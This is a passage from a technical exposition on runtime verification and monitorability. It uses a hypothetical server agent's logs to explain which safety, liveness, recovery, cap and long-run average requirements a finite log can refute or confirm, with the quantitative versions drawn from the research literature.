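An observer who could watch the whole infinite trace would check each level differently. For a safety property, the system breaks the requirement if and only if an alarm ever goes off. For recovery, the observer could use a lamp that is lit whenever no fault is outstanding, and the system meets the requirement exactly when the lamp is lit at infinitely many steps. Boker and colleagues represent "infinitely many a's" similarly, using a signal that equals 1 whenever the latest observation is an a and whose lim sup gives the truth value. For a persistence property, the observer needs an alarm that goes off only finitely often if the system complies.

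Expressing the limit on the long-run average takes an infinite series of alarms, one for each tolerance 1/m. Alarm m goes off whenever the running average exceeds r + 1/m, and the agent meets the limit exactly when every alarm goes off only finitely often. An observer with a finite log can count how often each alarm has gone off so far, but can't tell whether any alarm has gone off for the last time.

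Boker and colleagues also treat the level as a guide to how hard a requirement is to verify. An engineer can often prove a safety property with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness requires more complex methods such as ranking functions, which assign each state a number that keeps falling until the desired event happens.

The level also affects how much a controller must remember. Bose and colleagues study games in which a controller and a hostile environment move a token around a graph, and each move carries a weight. On finite graphs, the controller can secure the best possible average without any memory. On infinite graphs, the memory it needs depends on the variant of the limit. If each position offers only finitely many moves, a controller that knows its position and the number of steps taken can meet the lim inf limit whenever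 any controller can. A fixed amount of memory without a step count is not always enough. In one of their games, the environment first creates a deficit of any size, and the controller must then play long enough to offset it. No fixed memory can store an unbounded deficit, but the step count gives an upper bound on it.

This strategy works because a response property amounts to an endless list of finite tasks. For the lim inf limit, each task is to bring the running average within some tolerance of r once more, and the controller uses the step count to determine which task is next. For the strict lim sup limit, *Positionality in Σ₀² and a completeness result* proves that the controller needs no memory on any graph, finite or infinite. It also shows that on some graphs the controller does need memory for the non-strict version.

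A requirement's level does not by itself determine whether a log can refute it. "Restored at least once" is on the first level but has no bad prefixes. A second-level requirement may have some, for example if it combines recovery with a ban on unauthorised changes. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls the hierarchy orthogonal to the division into safety and liveness. If a requirement is in neither first-level class, it follows only that at least one violating trace has no bad prefix and at least one compliant trace has no good prefix. For recovery and the average limit, no violating trace has a bad prefix and no compliant trace has a good prefix.

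Temporal-logic requirements stay within the third level of the hierarchy, however deeply they nest □ and ◊. Every such formula defines an *ω-regular* property, one that a finite-state automaton reading infinite words can recognise. According to *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011), all these properties lie in both Π₃ and Σ₃.

### Three readings of "the agent recovers"

"The agent recovers from faults" can mean several things, and a log can settle only some of them. The table gives a formula for each of three common readings, along with the continuations that decide whether a log can refute or confirm it.

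| Reading | Formula | Continuation that meets it | Continuation that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restored at least once | ◊s | a restoration on the next line | no restoration ever, provided the log contains none |
| Every fault eventually followed by restoration | □(f → ◊s) | a restoration on the next line and no faults after it | a fault on every later line |
| Eventually fault-free for good | ◊□¬f | no fault on any later line | a fault on every later line |

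Every log can be continued in a way that meets any given one of the three readings, so no log can refute any of them. Only "restored at least once" has a good prefix, because nothing that happens after a restoration can break that requirement. Each of the other two can still be broken after any log, so no log can confirm them.

Amjad and colleagues apply the same pair of continuations to the rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. They conclude that a runtime monitor can never be useful for this rule. Bauer extends the point to requirements of the form □◊ψ, for any formula ψ. No monitor can reach a verdict on such a requirement unless ψ is trivially true or trivially false.

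"Restored at least once" is easy to confirm because it requires so little. The agent meets it by restoring service at line 5, even if a new fault at line 200 lasts forever. The formula ◊s can also fail on a trace with no faults, since such a trace need not contain a restoration. A company is therefore not checking reliability if it adopts this reading because a log can confirm it.

Neither of the other two readings implies the other. An agent that alternates forever between a fault and a restoration satisfies □(f → ◊s) but not ◊□¬f, because the faults never stop. If the only fault clears by itself and the agent never restores anything, the trace satisfies ◊□¬f but not □(f → ◊s), because s marks a restoration by the agent.

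Even the reading that requires recovery from every fault permits very poor service. Suppose the first outage lasts one line, the second two, the third four and so on, with one line of service after each. The agent recovers from every fault, but after 20 outages the log contains 1,048,575 lines of outage and 20 lines of service. Similarly, Boker and colleagues note that the average response time can be infinite even if every request gets a response.

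A long-run limit r below 1 on the share of lines with an outage would exclude this agent, because its share approaches 1. The limit also rules out an endless outage, which would push the share to 1 as well. For outages, the average limit is therefore stronger than the requirement that each one ends, but a log can refute neither.

### When restoration is no longer possible

The claim that no finite log can refute eventual recovery rests on an argument with three premises:

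1. A log refutes a requirement only if every possible continuation breaks the requirement.
2. Whatever the log contains, a restoration can still happen at some later step.
3. If a restoration happens and no fault follows it, every fault in the log has been followed by a restoration, as the requirement demands.

It follows that every log has a continuation that meets the requirement, so no log refutes it.

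The first premise is the definition of a bad prefix, under which a log that makes recovery extremely unlikely still does not refute the recovery requirement. The third premise depends on how the requirement is worded. It would be false if restoration had a deadline, because a late restoration would not count. It still holds if several services each need their own restoration, because a finite log contains only finitely many faults and the agent could repair them one after another.

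The second premise is a claim about the system. It always holds under the formal definitions, because they allow any log line at any step, but in reality some losses are permanent. If the agent deletes every copy of a customer database, including the backups, and "restoration" means getting the data back, then the log records an event after which no restoration can happen.

We can formalize this case by adding a mark d to the log for the loss of data that exists nowhere else, and counting it as a fault. As with the batch job that nobody can cancel, a prefix that ends in d is bad only relative to the traces that the system can produce, which here form the set K of traces in which no restoration follows a d. Every continuation of such a prefix in K contains a fault with no later restoration, so the log refutes the recovery requirement at the line where the loss occurs.

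A log without a d can still continue with a restoration and no further faults, and that continuation belongs to K, so the log is not bad relative to K. The only part of the recovery requirement that a log can refute is therefore the ban on irreversible losses. A company could state this ban as a separate rule, □¬d, which a log could refute without any assumption about what happens after a loss.

Whether a log can refute eventual recovery thus depends on which continuations the auditor considers possible. Ruling out continuations can add refutations and confirmations but never removes them, because a prefix that is bad for a set of continuations stays bad when some of them are ruled out. If the company knows that an independent device restores service within 60 steps of any fault, every possible trace meets the requirement, and the auditor can confirm this before the log begins.

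These verdicts are only as reliable as K, the set of continuations they assume. If an employee finds an intact copy of the database on an old laptop, K was the wrong set, and the auditor has to withdraw the refutation. The refutation of a cumulative cap doesn't depend on K, because it uses only the costs already in the log.

Whether a log can refute the average limit also depends on which continuations are considered possible. A log refutes the limit if every possible continuation has a long-run average above r. Suppose r is 0.1 and at line 5,000 the agent starts an unstoppable process that makes an unauthorised change on every fifth line for ever. The long-run average will be at least 0.2, so the log refutes the limit at line 5,000, even if the agent had made no unauthorised changes before then. If the process made a change only on every twentieth line, it would contribute 0.05 to the long-run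 average, and the log would not refute the limit.

Permanent shutdown, by contrast, makes it possible to confirm the limit from the log. If a stopped agent incurs no further cost, its long-run average is certain to be zero from the moment of shutdown, even if it made an unauthorised change on every one of its first million lines. A company that wants those lines to count against the agent needs a different limit, on the average over some fixed period.

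## Classes of monitorability and requirements that mix kinds

A monitor can detect every breach of the cumulative cap from a log, but no breach of the long-run average limit. Many requirements fall between these extremes, because a log is enough to reach a verdict on some traces but never on others. Computer scientists call a requirement "monitorable" if it is worth monitoring, but they disagree about how often a verdict must be possible.

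Part of the disagreement arises because Pnueli and Zaks (2006) defined only what it means for a property to be monitorable after a given prefix, which is that some finite continuation of that prefix is good or bad. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways of applying this definition to the property itself. The stricter reading requires that a verdict remain possible after every prefix, while the looser one requires this for at least one prefix. Most later authors use the stricter reading, but the looser one seems closer to the original intent, since Pnueli and Zaks called a property non-monitorable only if no prefix could lead to a verdict.

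Other authors reserve the word "monitorable" for safety properties, or for some of them. Aceto and colleagues open with an example that, in the agent's terms, is the rule that it must make no unauthorised change and must restore service at least once. This rule is monitorable under both readings of Pnueli and Zaks, because an unauthorised change can refute it at any time. It is not a safety property, because an agent that does nothing forever breaks it without producing a bad prefix.

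### Traces that never get a verdict

Amjad and colleagues compare the senses of "monitorable" by looking at the traces on which no verdict ever arrives. The *interior* of a property P is the set of traces that have a good prefix. The safety closure cl(P) is the set of traces that have no bad prefix. A trace in cl(P) but outside the interior has neither, so its observer stays undecided for ever. These traces make up the *frontier* of P, and each sense of "monitorable" limits how large the frontier may be:

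- P is *weakly monitorable* if the frontier is not the set of all traces. At least one prefix is then good or bad, so a definite verdict is possible at the start.
- P is monitorable in the sense of Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart (BLS) if the frontier has an empty interior. No prefix then has all its continuations in the frontier, so a definite verdict always remains possible.
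- P is *strongly monitorable* if the frontier is empty. Every trace then gets a verdict after finitely many steps.

The BLS condition excludes *ugly prefixes*, which no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad prefix. An undecided prefix need not be ugly. For example, a log with no restoration leaves "the agent restores service at least once" undecided, but a single later restoration would confirm the requirement.

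The cap is its own closure, and its interior is empty because no log can confirm it. Its frontier is therefore the set of all traces that stay within the cap. An agent that complies never gets a verdict, but no prefix is ugly, because the agent could still exceed C. Safety properties in general have no ugly prefixes, because any undecided log has a continuation that violates the property and becomes bad after finitely many steps. Guarantee properties have none either, because any undecided log has a continuation that meets the requirement and becomes good.

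Each of the three senses is strictly more demanding than the one before. Amjad and colleagues separate weak from BLS monitorability with a formula that, for the agent, could read "the agent restores service infinitely often, or line 2 shows no fault". A log with no fault in line 2 confirms the rule. If line 2 does show a fault, the rule holds only if the agent restores service infinitely often. No log can settle that, so every log with a fault in line 2 is ugly.

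A company can also lose weak monitorability by combining rules. Suppose a second rule is "the agent restores service infinitely often, or line 2 shows a fault". Each rule is weakly monitorable because line 2 can confirm it. But line 2 cannot meet the conditions in both rules, so together they require infinitely many restorations, and no log can confirm or refute the combination.

Combining BLS-monitorable requirements with "and", "or" or "not" gives a requirement that is also BLS monitorable. For "and", any log can be extended until it confirms or refutes the first requirement. If it refutes the first, it refutes the combined requirement. If it confirms the first, it can be extended further until it confirms or refutes the second, which settles the combined requirement. The argument fails when "and" joins infinitely many requirements. "The agent restores service at least i times" has no ugly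 prefix for any i, but the combination of these requirements for every i is that the agent restores service infinitely many times, and every prefix is ugly for that requirement.

Finite combinations of safety and guarantee properties are called *obligation properties*, and so none of them has an ugly prefix. Bauer's *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* reports that Falcone and colleagues first concluded that only obligation properties were monitorable, and later corrected this. A construction by Amjad and colleagues yields counterexamples such as "the agent restores service infinitely often, or makes an unauthorised change at some step". An unauthorised change after any log would confirm this rule, so no prefix is ugly, but the rule is not an obligation property. It is also useless to monitor, because an auditor could never refute it and could confirm it only after an unauthorised change.

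Strong monitorability is much narrower. Amjad and colleagues prove that the strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties, such as "line 1 shows no fault". Because each line of the agent's log can take only six forms, every such property has a fixed step by which all traces have a verdict. If there were undecided prefixes of every length, at least one of the six first lines would begin undecided prefixes of every length, at least one of the six second lines would extend it in the same way, and so on. The resulting trace would never get a verdict, which contradicts strong monitorability. A strongly monitorable requirement on this agent therefore concerns only a fixed number of lines at the start of the log, as it would if the run had a known length.

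### Always, sometimes or never

The three senses do not distinguish refutation from confirmation, a difference that matters to a company that wants to catch violations. Havelund and Peled classify properties separately for each verdict. A property is *always finitely refutable* if every violating trace has a bad prefix, *sometimes* finitely refutable if only some violating traces have one, and *never* finitely refutable if none does. It is always, sometimes or never *finitely satisfiable* depending on whether all, only some or none of its satisfying traces have a good prefix.

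Four of these six classes already have names. The always refutable properties are the safety properties, the never refutable ones are the liveness properties, the always satisfiable ones are the guarantee properties, and the never satisfiable ones are the co-liveness properties. The two "sometimes" classes cover everything else.

The table applies both schemes to the requirements on the agent. It assumes that costs, faults and restorations can always still occur, and that r is at least 0 and below 1.

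| Requirement | Finitely refutable | Finitely satisfiable | Weakly monitorable | BLS monitorable (no ugly prefix) | Strongly monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 shows no fault | always | always | yes | yes | yes |
| Cumulative cap | always | never | yes | yes | no |
| Restored at least once | never | always | yes | yes | no |
| Restored infinitely often, or line 2 shows no fault | never | sometimes | yes | no | no |
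| Every fault eventually followed by restoration | never | never | no | no | no |
| Eventually fault-free for good | never | never | no | no | no |
| Long-run average limit | never | never | no | no | no |

The last three requirements belong to the Borel classes Π₂, Σ₂ and Π₃ respectively, but an auditor can neither confirm nor refute any of them from a finite log. Havelund and Peled say that such properties have "zero monitoring information".

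Each verdict has one of three labels, which gives nine combinations. If either label is "always", the property is a safety or a guarantee property and has no ugly prefix. If both are "never", every prefix is ugly. The other three combinations each contain some properties with ugly prefixes and some without, so the labels alone do not determine whether a property is BLS monitorable.

Havelund and Peled call a property that is sometimes refutable and sometimes satisfiable a *quaestio*. One of their examples, translated to this setting, requires that line 2 show no unauthorised change and that either line 1 show no fault or the agent restore service infinitely often. If line 1 shows no fault, line 2 determines whether the rule is satisfied or refuted. If line 1 shows a fault, an unauthorised change in line 2 refutes the rule, but if line 2 shows no such change, the auditor has an ugly prefix.

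Havelund and Peled argue that monitoring such a rule can still be worthwhile while a verdict is possible. They call the rule "weakly monitorable" and use the term only for properties that have some ugly prefixes, whereas Amjad and colleagues also apply it to properties that have none. Havelund and Peled's algorithm tracks which verdicts remain possible, so an operator can switch the monitor off when none remain.

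For temporal-logic formulas, a program can find this point in advance. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* describes a procedure that turns a formula into a finite-state machine whose states are labelled "confirmed", "refuted" or "?". An ugly prefix leads to a "?" state from which the machine can never reach a "confirmed" or "refuted" state. The formula is BLS monitorable exactly when the machine cannot reach such a "?" state.

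### A cap combined with a demand for restorations

Suppose the company requires the agent to stay within the cap C and to restore service infinitely often. This combined requirement has no ugly prefix. If a log's running total S_n is already above C, the log refutes the requirement. Otherwise, adding C + 1 − S_n lines, each recording an unauthorised change, takes the total past C and refutes it. With a cap of 100 and a total of 40, that takes 61 lines. The combined requirement is therefore BLS monitorable, even though requiring infinitely many restorations is not even weakly monitorable by itself.

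A log can refute the combination only by exceeding the cap. If S_n is at most C, the agent could restore service on every later line and make no more unauthorised changes, which would meet both parts. No log within the cap is therefore bad, and the safety closure of the combination is the cap. An agent that stops restoring service at line 200 and keeps its total at 40 violates the requirement, but the violation never appears in a finite log. No log can confirm compliance either, because the agent could always exceed the cap later. In Havelund and Peled's scheme, the combination is sometimes refutable and never satisfiable.

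"Line 2 shows no fault, and the agent restores service infinitely often" has the same two labels, but any log whose line 2 shows no fault is ugly. The cap prevents ugly prefixes because the agent can break it at any time, whereas the rule about line 2 can't be broken after that line is written. In both cases, a log cannot check whether the agent restores service infinitely often.

Adding an unrelated ban to a recovery requirement can also make it BLS monitorable. Havelund and Peled cite the rule that a response must eventually follow every request, which is not monitorable, and a version that is monitorable because it also forbids requests at two consecutive steps. Whatever the log already contains, two consecutive requests would refute the longer rule, but a monitor still can't detect that a request will never get a response. A supplier could truthfully say that its monitor for the longer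 rule covers a "monitorable" requirement, even though it can't check the part that customers care about.

### Excusing a breach that is eventually remedied

Replacing "and" with "or" has the opposite effect. Suppose the company accepts an agent that stays within the cap or restores service infinitely often. No log can refute this requirement, even one that shows the agent exceeding the cap, because any log can continue with a restoration on every line. No log can confirm it either, because the agent could exceed the cap and then never restore service again. Every prefix is therefore ugly, including the empty one, so monitoring gives no information about this requirement, as with the average limit.

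A prefix is bad for "P or Q" exactly when it is bad for both P and Q, so if Q has no bad prefixes, neither does "P or Q". For example, no finite record can refute a complete ban on unauthorised changes if the ban has the exception "unless the agent restores service infinitely often".

If a rule excuses any breach that the agent eventually remedies, and sets no deadline for the remedy, an auditor cannot prove a violation from the log while a remedy remains possible. For example, a company might cap unauthorised changes at 100 but accept a higher total if the agent eventually reverses the excess. After 10,000 unauthorised changes and no reversals, the agent can still claim that it will reverse the excess, and the auditor cannot disprove this.

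The result is slightly different when the exception is a single event, as in the rule "the agent stays within the cap, or files an incident report at some step". Once the agent files a report, the log confirms compliance, whatever the agent does later. Until then, the log can't refute the rule, because the agent may still file one.

The company can avoid the problem by making the remedy an additional duty instead of an exception. "Stay within the cap, and eventually reverse every unauthorised change" keeps all the bad prefixes of the cap, because a log that refutes one part of a conjunction refutes the whole. The contract could still reduce the penalty for an agent that has made amends, without excusing the breach. If the company keeps the exception, it needs a deadline for the remedy or a justified assumption about when a remedy becomes impossible.

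### What a monitor promises

"Monitorable" describes a requirement, but someone who installs a monitor also needs to know what its silence means. Aceto and colleagues therefore classify requirements by the guarantees that a monitor for them can give. Every monitor must be *sound*, which means that its verdicts are never wrong. This is a weak demand by itself, since a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every requirement. Beyond soundness, a monitor can be:

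- *informative*, if it gives a verdict on at least one finite execution;
- *persistently informative*, if after any finite execution there is still a continuation on which it gives a verdict;
- *partially complete*, if it detects every violation or detects every satisfaction;
- *complete*, if it detects both.

These guarantees match existing definitions of monitorability. Aceto and colleagues prove that an informative monitor exists exactly for weakly monitorable properties, which meet the looser reading of Pnueli and Zaks's definition. A persistently informative monitor exists exactly for properties with no ugly prefixes, which meet the stricter reading. Partial completeness is possible exactly for safety and guarantee properties.

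The cap alone and the cap combined with infinitely many restorations are both monitorable in the BLS sense, but the absence of an alarm shows less for the combined requirement. A monitor for the cap alone can detect every violation, so if it ran for ever without raising an alarm, the agent would have complied. A monitor for the combined requirement is persistently informative but can't be partially complete, and it could run for ever without raising an alarm even if the agent never restored service.

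Aceto and colleagues also show that a requirement that finite automata can recognise has an informative monitor only if it can be written in one of two forms. One is "A and B", where A is a safety property that some log can refute. The other is "A or B", where A is a guarantee property that some log can confirm. B can be anything, and a monitor built from A alone does not check it. They point out that the monitor's value depends on the choice of A, and they leave open how to extract the A that preserves the most information. For refutations, the ideal choice is the requirement's safety closure, because it has all the same bad prefixes. When the requirement combines the cap with infinitely many restorations, the safety closure is the cap.

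Their framework also counts executions that stop, including one that ends before its first step. A complete monitor must judge that execution too, and because its verdicts are irrevocable, the same verdict applies to every longer execution. Complete monitors therefore exist only for the requirement that every execution meets and the one that no execution meets. On infinite traces, a complete monitor can also handle requirements such as "line 1 shows no fault", because the first line is certain to arrive.

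### Provisional verdicts

Many practical requirements get no definite verdict. For these, *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) proposes the logic RV-LTL, which splits the verdict "undecided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false".

RV-LTL keeps definite verdicts for good and bad prefixes, following two of its design principles. *Impartiality* rules out a definite verdict while both outcomes remain possible, and *anticipation* requires one as soon as every continuation leads to the same outcome. For any other prefix, RV-LTL evaluates the formula as if the log were complete, so "eventually p" holds only if p has already occurred, and "always p" holds if p has not failed so far.

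For the recovery requirement □(f → ◊s), the provisional verdict is "presumably true" when no fault is outstanding and "presumably false" when one is. Here is how it changes on a log with two outages:

| Log so far | Definite verdict | RV-LTL verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1–199: no fault | none | presumably true |
| Line 200: a fault appears | none | presumably false |
| Line 230: the agent restores service | none | presumably true |
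| Line 900: a new fault appears | none | presumably false |

The verdict changes at lines 200, 230 and 900, and it can keep changing forever. The agent complies exactly when the verdict "presumably true" appears infinitely often, and a finite log is never enough to establish that.

The share of favourable verdicts is also a poor guide to compliance. The agent whose outages keep doubling in length recovers from every fault, yet its provisional verdict is "presumably false" on nearly every line. An agent that runs without a fault for a million lines and then fails permanently gets a million favourable verdicts on a trace that violates the requirement.

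For other formulas, the provisional verdict depends only on the last line. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that is on at every other step and is required to be on infinitely often. The light meets this requirement, but the verdict is "presumably false" whenever the observation ends with the light off. Similarly, an agent that restores service on every thousandth line meets □◊s, yet its verdict is "presumably false" on 999 of every 1,000 lines. Amjad and colleagues call the method ad hoc because it treats an interrupted log as a finished one.

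The provisional verdict is always "presumably true" for a safety property and "presumably false" for a guarantee property, so in either case it adds nothing to "undecided". Provisional verdicts are more useful for a requirement with several parts. If the company demands both the cap and recovery from every fault, RV-LTL gives a final "false" when the total exceeds C, and before that its provisional verdict shows whether a fault is outstanding. If the company instead requires only one of the two, an agent that has exceeded the cap by 10,000 changes gets "presumably true" whenever service is up.

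As Aceto and colleagues note, revocable verdicts make every property monitorable but guarantee nothing beyond soundness. Even so, a verdict of "presumably false" on the recovery requirement is a reason to send an engineer, because it means a fault is outstanding now.

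## Bounds on numerical values

A verdict is a coarse summary of a log. With a cap of 100, agents with running totals of 3 and 97 both get "undecided". But the first agent's lifetime total is at least 3 and the second's is at least 97, and both bounds hold whatever the log later records. An auditor can state such bounds without fixing a cap.

*Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, 2023) extended the theory of safety and liveness from requirements to numerical values, and Boker and colleagues developed it further. A *quantitative property* Φ assigns a value to every trace, such as a total, an average or a response time. A requirement is the special case with two values, "false" and "true", where "true" is the higher.

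### The values still possible

The ghost monitor, which tracks the truth values that are still possible, also works for numbers. After each step it holds the set of values that Φ takes on the continuations of the log. New lines can remove values from this set but never add any. The monitor can reject the hypothesis "the value is at least v" once the upper end of the set falls below v, and "the value is at most v" once the lower end rises above v.

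Let sup be the least upper bound of the values on all continuations β of a prefix w, and inf the greatest lower bound. For numbers, the definitions are:

- Φ is *safe* if every trace t with Φ(t) < v has a prefix w such that sup Φ(wβ) < v, for every v.
- Φ is *co-safe* if every trace t with Φ(t) > v has a prefix w such that inf Φ(wβ) > v, for every v.

When the values are true and false, "the value is at least true" means that the trace meets the requirement, so the first definition reduces to Alpern and Schneider's. When the values are numbers, Φ is safe exactly when "the value is at least v" is a safety property for every threshold v.

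If the definition used "more than v" instead of "at least v", v could be the trace's own value, and the upper end would have to reach that value after finitely many steps. Boker and colleagues reject this version as too restrictive, because the upper end often approaches that value without ever reaching it.

A log can also rule out many values without moving either end of the set of possible values. In an example from Boker and colleagues, adapted to the agent, a trace's value is the line number of its first fault, or 0 if no fault ever appears. After 1,000 lines without a fault, the possible values are 0, 1,001, 1,002 and so on. On a fault-free trace, the log eventually rules out each value except 0. But it never refutes "the value is at least 1", because a fault could still appear, so the property is not safe.

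Φ is *live* if, for every trace whose value is below the highest possible one, there is a wrong hypothesis "the value is at least v" that no prefix of the trace refutes. It is *co-live* if the same holds for "at most v" on every trace whose value is above the lowest possible one. A log may still refute other hypotheses about a live property, because the definition requires only one such unrefuted hypothesis per trace.

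### Minimal, maximal and average response time

The system in this example again emits requests (rq), grants (gr), clock ticks (tk) and other observations (oo). The response time of a request is the number of ticks before the next grant, or infinity if no grant ever comes. The table lists the values still possible for the minimal, maximal and average response time. Each row continues the log of the row above.

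| Log | Minimal | Maximal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |
| rq tk tk tk gr | 0 to 3 | 3 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |
| … rq tk gr | 0 to 1 | 3 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |
| … rq tk tk tk tk tk | 0 to 1 | 5 to ∞ | 0 to ∞ |

The first grant comes after three ticks, so the minimal response time can no longer exceed 3. The second comes after one tick, which refutes "the minimum is at least 2". The minimum could still be 0, because the next request could get an immediate grant. The log can therefore refute every wrong lower bound on the minimum, which makes the minimal response time safe.

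For the maximal response time, the lower end rises while the upper end stays at infinity. The third request has no grant yet, but its fifth tick refutes "the maximum is at most 4". The log can refute every wrong upper bound in this way, so the maximal response time is co-safe. It is also live, because some later request might never get a grant.

An auditor can use the maximum to report on a requirement that no log can refute. If a fault appeared at line 200 and service is still out at line 1,000, the recovery requirement remains undecided, but the longest outage lasts at least 800 lines. If service never returns, this lower bound eventually exceeds any given finite limit on the outage's length and so refutes it, although no log proves that the outage is infinite.

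No log, however, refutes any bound on the average response time. Boker and colleagues define this average as the lim inf of the total waiting time so far divided by the number of requests so far. After the last row of the table, the three requests have waited nine ticks in total, an average of 3. If the log continues with ticks for ever, the average grows to infinity. If it continues with a grant and then an endless alternation of requests and immediate grants, the average falls to 0. Suitable later response times can produce any value in between, so the average is both live and co-live.

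Boker and colleagues also call the average response time prefix-independent, which is not quite right. If requests stop after the tenth, the average depends entirely on those ten response times. The result does not depend on that claim, because either of the two continuations can follow any log.

A minimum can also become impossible to refute when it excludes exceptional cases. Boker and colleagues define a "tail-minimal" response time, the highest lower bound that holds for all but finitely many responses. They recommend it as a measure of long-term performance because a few early outliers do not affect it. But a finite log contains only finitely many responses, so the whole log has no effect on the measure, and every value remains possible.

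### Total, discounted and average cost

The lifetime total cost works like the maximal response time. After n steps, the total is at least S_n, and it has no upper limit if later steps can always add a fixed cost. The log refutes every wrong hypothesis of the form "the total is at most v", so total cost is co-safe under these definitions.

This is consistent with the cap on the total being a safety property, because Boker and colleagues treat higher values as better, as with "true" and "false", and define safety by wrong *lower* bounds. With costs, lower values are better and the auditor wants to refute wrong *upper* bounds. Boker and colleagues prove that a property is co-safe exactly when the same property with the order of values reversed is safe, so total cost is safe once lower totals count as higher values. Whether a cost measure is called "safe" or "co-safe" can therefore depend on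 which order of values a paper uses.

The limit on later costs that makes discounted caps refutable also means that each new line of the record narrows the range of possible values for a discounted total. If the costs x₀, x₁, x₂, … lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor λ is below 1, the total is x₀ + λx₁ + λ²x₂ + …, and the costs after the first n steps add at most λⁿ/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.9, the total is at most 10, and later costs can add at most about 3.5 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 20 and 0.05 after 50.

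Boker and colleagues call a numerical property *discounting* if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number n such that any two traces with the same first n steps have values less than ε apart. They prove that, when each step has only finitely many possible observations, the discounting properties are exactly those that are both safe and co-safe. For such a property, a log can refute every wrong upper or lower bound on the value.

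To compare the three measures, suppose an agent makes an unauthorised change on every fifth line, and each change counts as 1. After 50 lines the log contains 10 changes.

| Measure | Values still possible | A hypothesis the log refutes | Class when higher values count as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime total | 10 or more | "at most 9" | co-safe and live |
| Discounted total, λ = 0.9 | 1.59 to 1.65 | "at most 1.5", "at least 1.7" | safe and co-safe |
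| Long-run average | 0 to 1 | none | live and co-live |

For the long-run average, the log narrows nothing, because the first 50 lines have no effect on it.

Discounting gives precise bounds because it gives the distant future almost no weight. Suppose one agent behaves perfectly for 50 lines and then makes an unauthorised change on every line after that. Its discounted cost is about 0.05. An agent that makes a single unauthorised change, on its first line, has a discounted cost of 1. A company that plans to run an agent for years would surely prefer the second.

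A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion but makes the bounds tighten more slowly. With λ = 0.99, the sum can reach 100, and the steps after the first 50 can still add up to 60.5. The remainder does not fall below 0.05 until step 757.

Henzinger and colleagues also define an approximate form of safety, which allows an error of α. A property is *α-safe* if, whenever a trace has a value below v, all the possible values after some prefix of the trace are below v + α. They prove that a monitor with finitely many states can approximate any property that is both safe and co-safe to within finite errors. For the discounted total with λ = 0.9, a monitor that uses only the first 66 lines stays accurate to within 0.01 however long the trace continues. The long-run average of costs between 0 and 1 is α-safe only if α is at least 1, which is the width of the whole range of values, so approximate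 safety does not help with the average.

### The numerical safety closure

The safety closure also has a numerical version. For a trace t, it is

cl(Φ)(t) = inf over the prefixes w of t of sup Φ(wβ).

The inner term is the least upper bound on the values still possible after w, and the closure is the level to which this bound falls as the log grows. Boker and colleagues prove that the closure is the lowest safe property that is never below Φ. Φ is safe exactly when it equals its closure, and live exactly when its closure is strictly above it on every trace where Φ is below the highest possible value.

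The decomposition theorem states that every quantitative property Φ is the pointwise minimum of its safety closure and a live property Ψ. Ψ(t) is the highest possible value wherever Φ and its closure agree, and Φ(t) everywhere else. Where the two agree, the minimum is the closure, which equals Φ. Where they differ, Ψ equals Φ and the closure is higher, so the minimum is again Φ. Ψ is live because its own closure lies above it on every trace where Ψ is below the highest value. On such a trace, Ψ equals Φ and lies below the closure of Φ. Since Ψ is never below Φ, the closure of Ψ is at least as high as that of Φ, and so it lies above Ψ.

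Boker and colleagues illustrate the theorem with response times. Fix a bound of, say, 10 ticks. Let Φ be the average response time if no response takes more than 10 ticks, and 0 if one does. The two parts are then:

- The safety closure is 10 as long as every response stays within the bound, and 0 on any trace that breaks it.
- The live part is the average response time on traces that respect the bound, and 10 on traces that break it.

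Suppose every response takes four ticks. Φ is 4, but its closure is 10, because after any prefix the later responses could take ten ticks each. As long as every response stays within the ten-tick bound, the log cannot lower the highest value Φ can still take. If one request waits for an eleventh tick, that value immediately drops from 10 to 0. A monitor can therefore use the log to enforce the bound on single responses, but not to determine anything about the average below that bound.

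A value of 0 penalizes a breach only if higher values are better, but lower response times are normally better. If the value is a cost, a breach should receive the worst value, 10. The dual theorem then applies. It states that every property is the pointwise *maximum* of a co-safe part and a co-live part. Here the co-safe part is 0 until a response exceeds ten ticks and 10 from then on, and the co-live part again contains the average.

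### Averages in finite-state models

No finite log can refute a bound on the long-run average if any cost can follow any other. A model of a particular system may restrict which costs can follow which. A *quantitative automaton* is a finite-state model whose transitions carry numbers called weights. An input trace moves the automaton from state to state, and a value function, such as the lim inf of the running average, turns the resulting weights into one value. A nondeterministic automaton may have several runs on the same trace, and the trace gets the highest value that these runs reach or approach.

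*Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) models the long-run average power consumption of a device with two inputs, "hi" and "lo". The highest possible average is 6, reached when every input is "hi". If every input is "lo", the average is 2, and a finite prefix of this trace lowers the highest average still possible from 6 to 4. That prefix refutes "the average is at least 5", but no finite prefix of the trace refutes "the average is at least 3", which is also false. The automaton is neither safe nor live.

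A finite log can bound the average here because some of the device's moves are irreversible. Once the device permanently leaves a group of states, it can no longer reach the averages that were possible only in those states. A long-run average depends on what the system keeps repeating, so the highest average still possible from a state is the highest average weight of any cycle reachable from it. Boker and colleagues use this to construct the safety closure. They compute this value for each state and replace the weight of every transition with the value of its target state. Along any run, the new weights never rise, and they eventually settle on the value of the closure.

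The bound of 4 is an upper bound, so it confirms a limit of 4 on power consumption. Refuting a limit takes a lower bound. Suppose a model of the server agent has a normal mode, where each step has a value of 0 or 1, and a degraded mode, where each step has a value of at least 0.5. The agent can never leave degraded mode. Any average from 0 to 1 is possible while the agent is in normal mode, but once it enters degraded mode the average must be between 0.5 and 1. The first line recorded in degraded mode therefore refutes a limit of 0.1 on the average. An agent that stays in normal mode and makes a change, with a value of 1, on every line also breaks this limit, but its record never refutes it.

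### Checking automata with software

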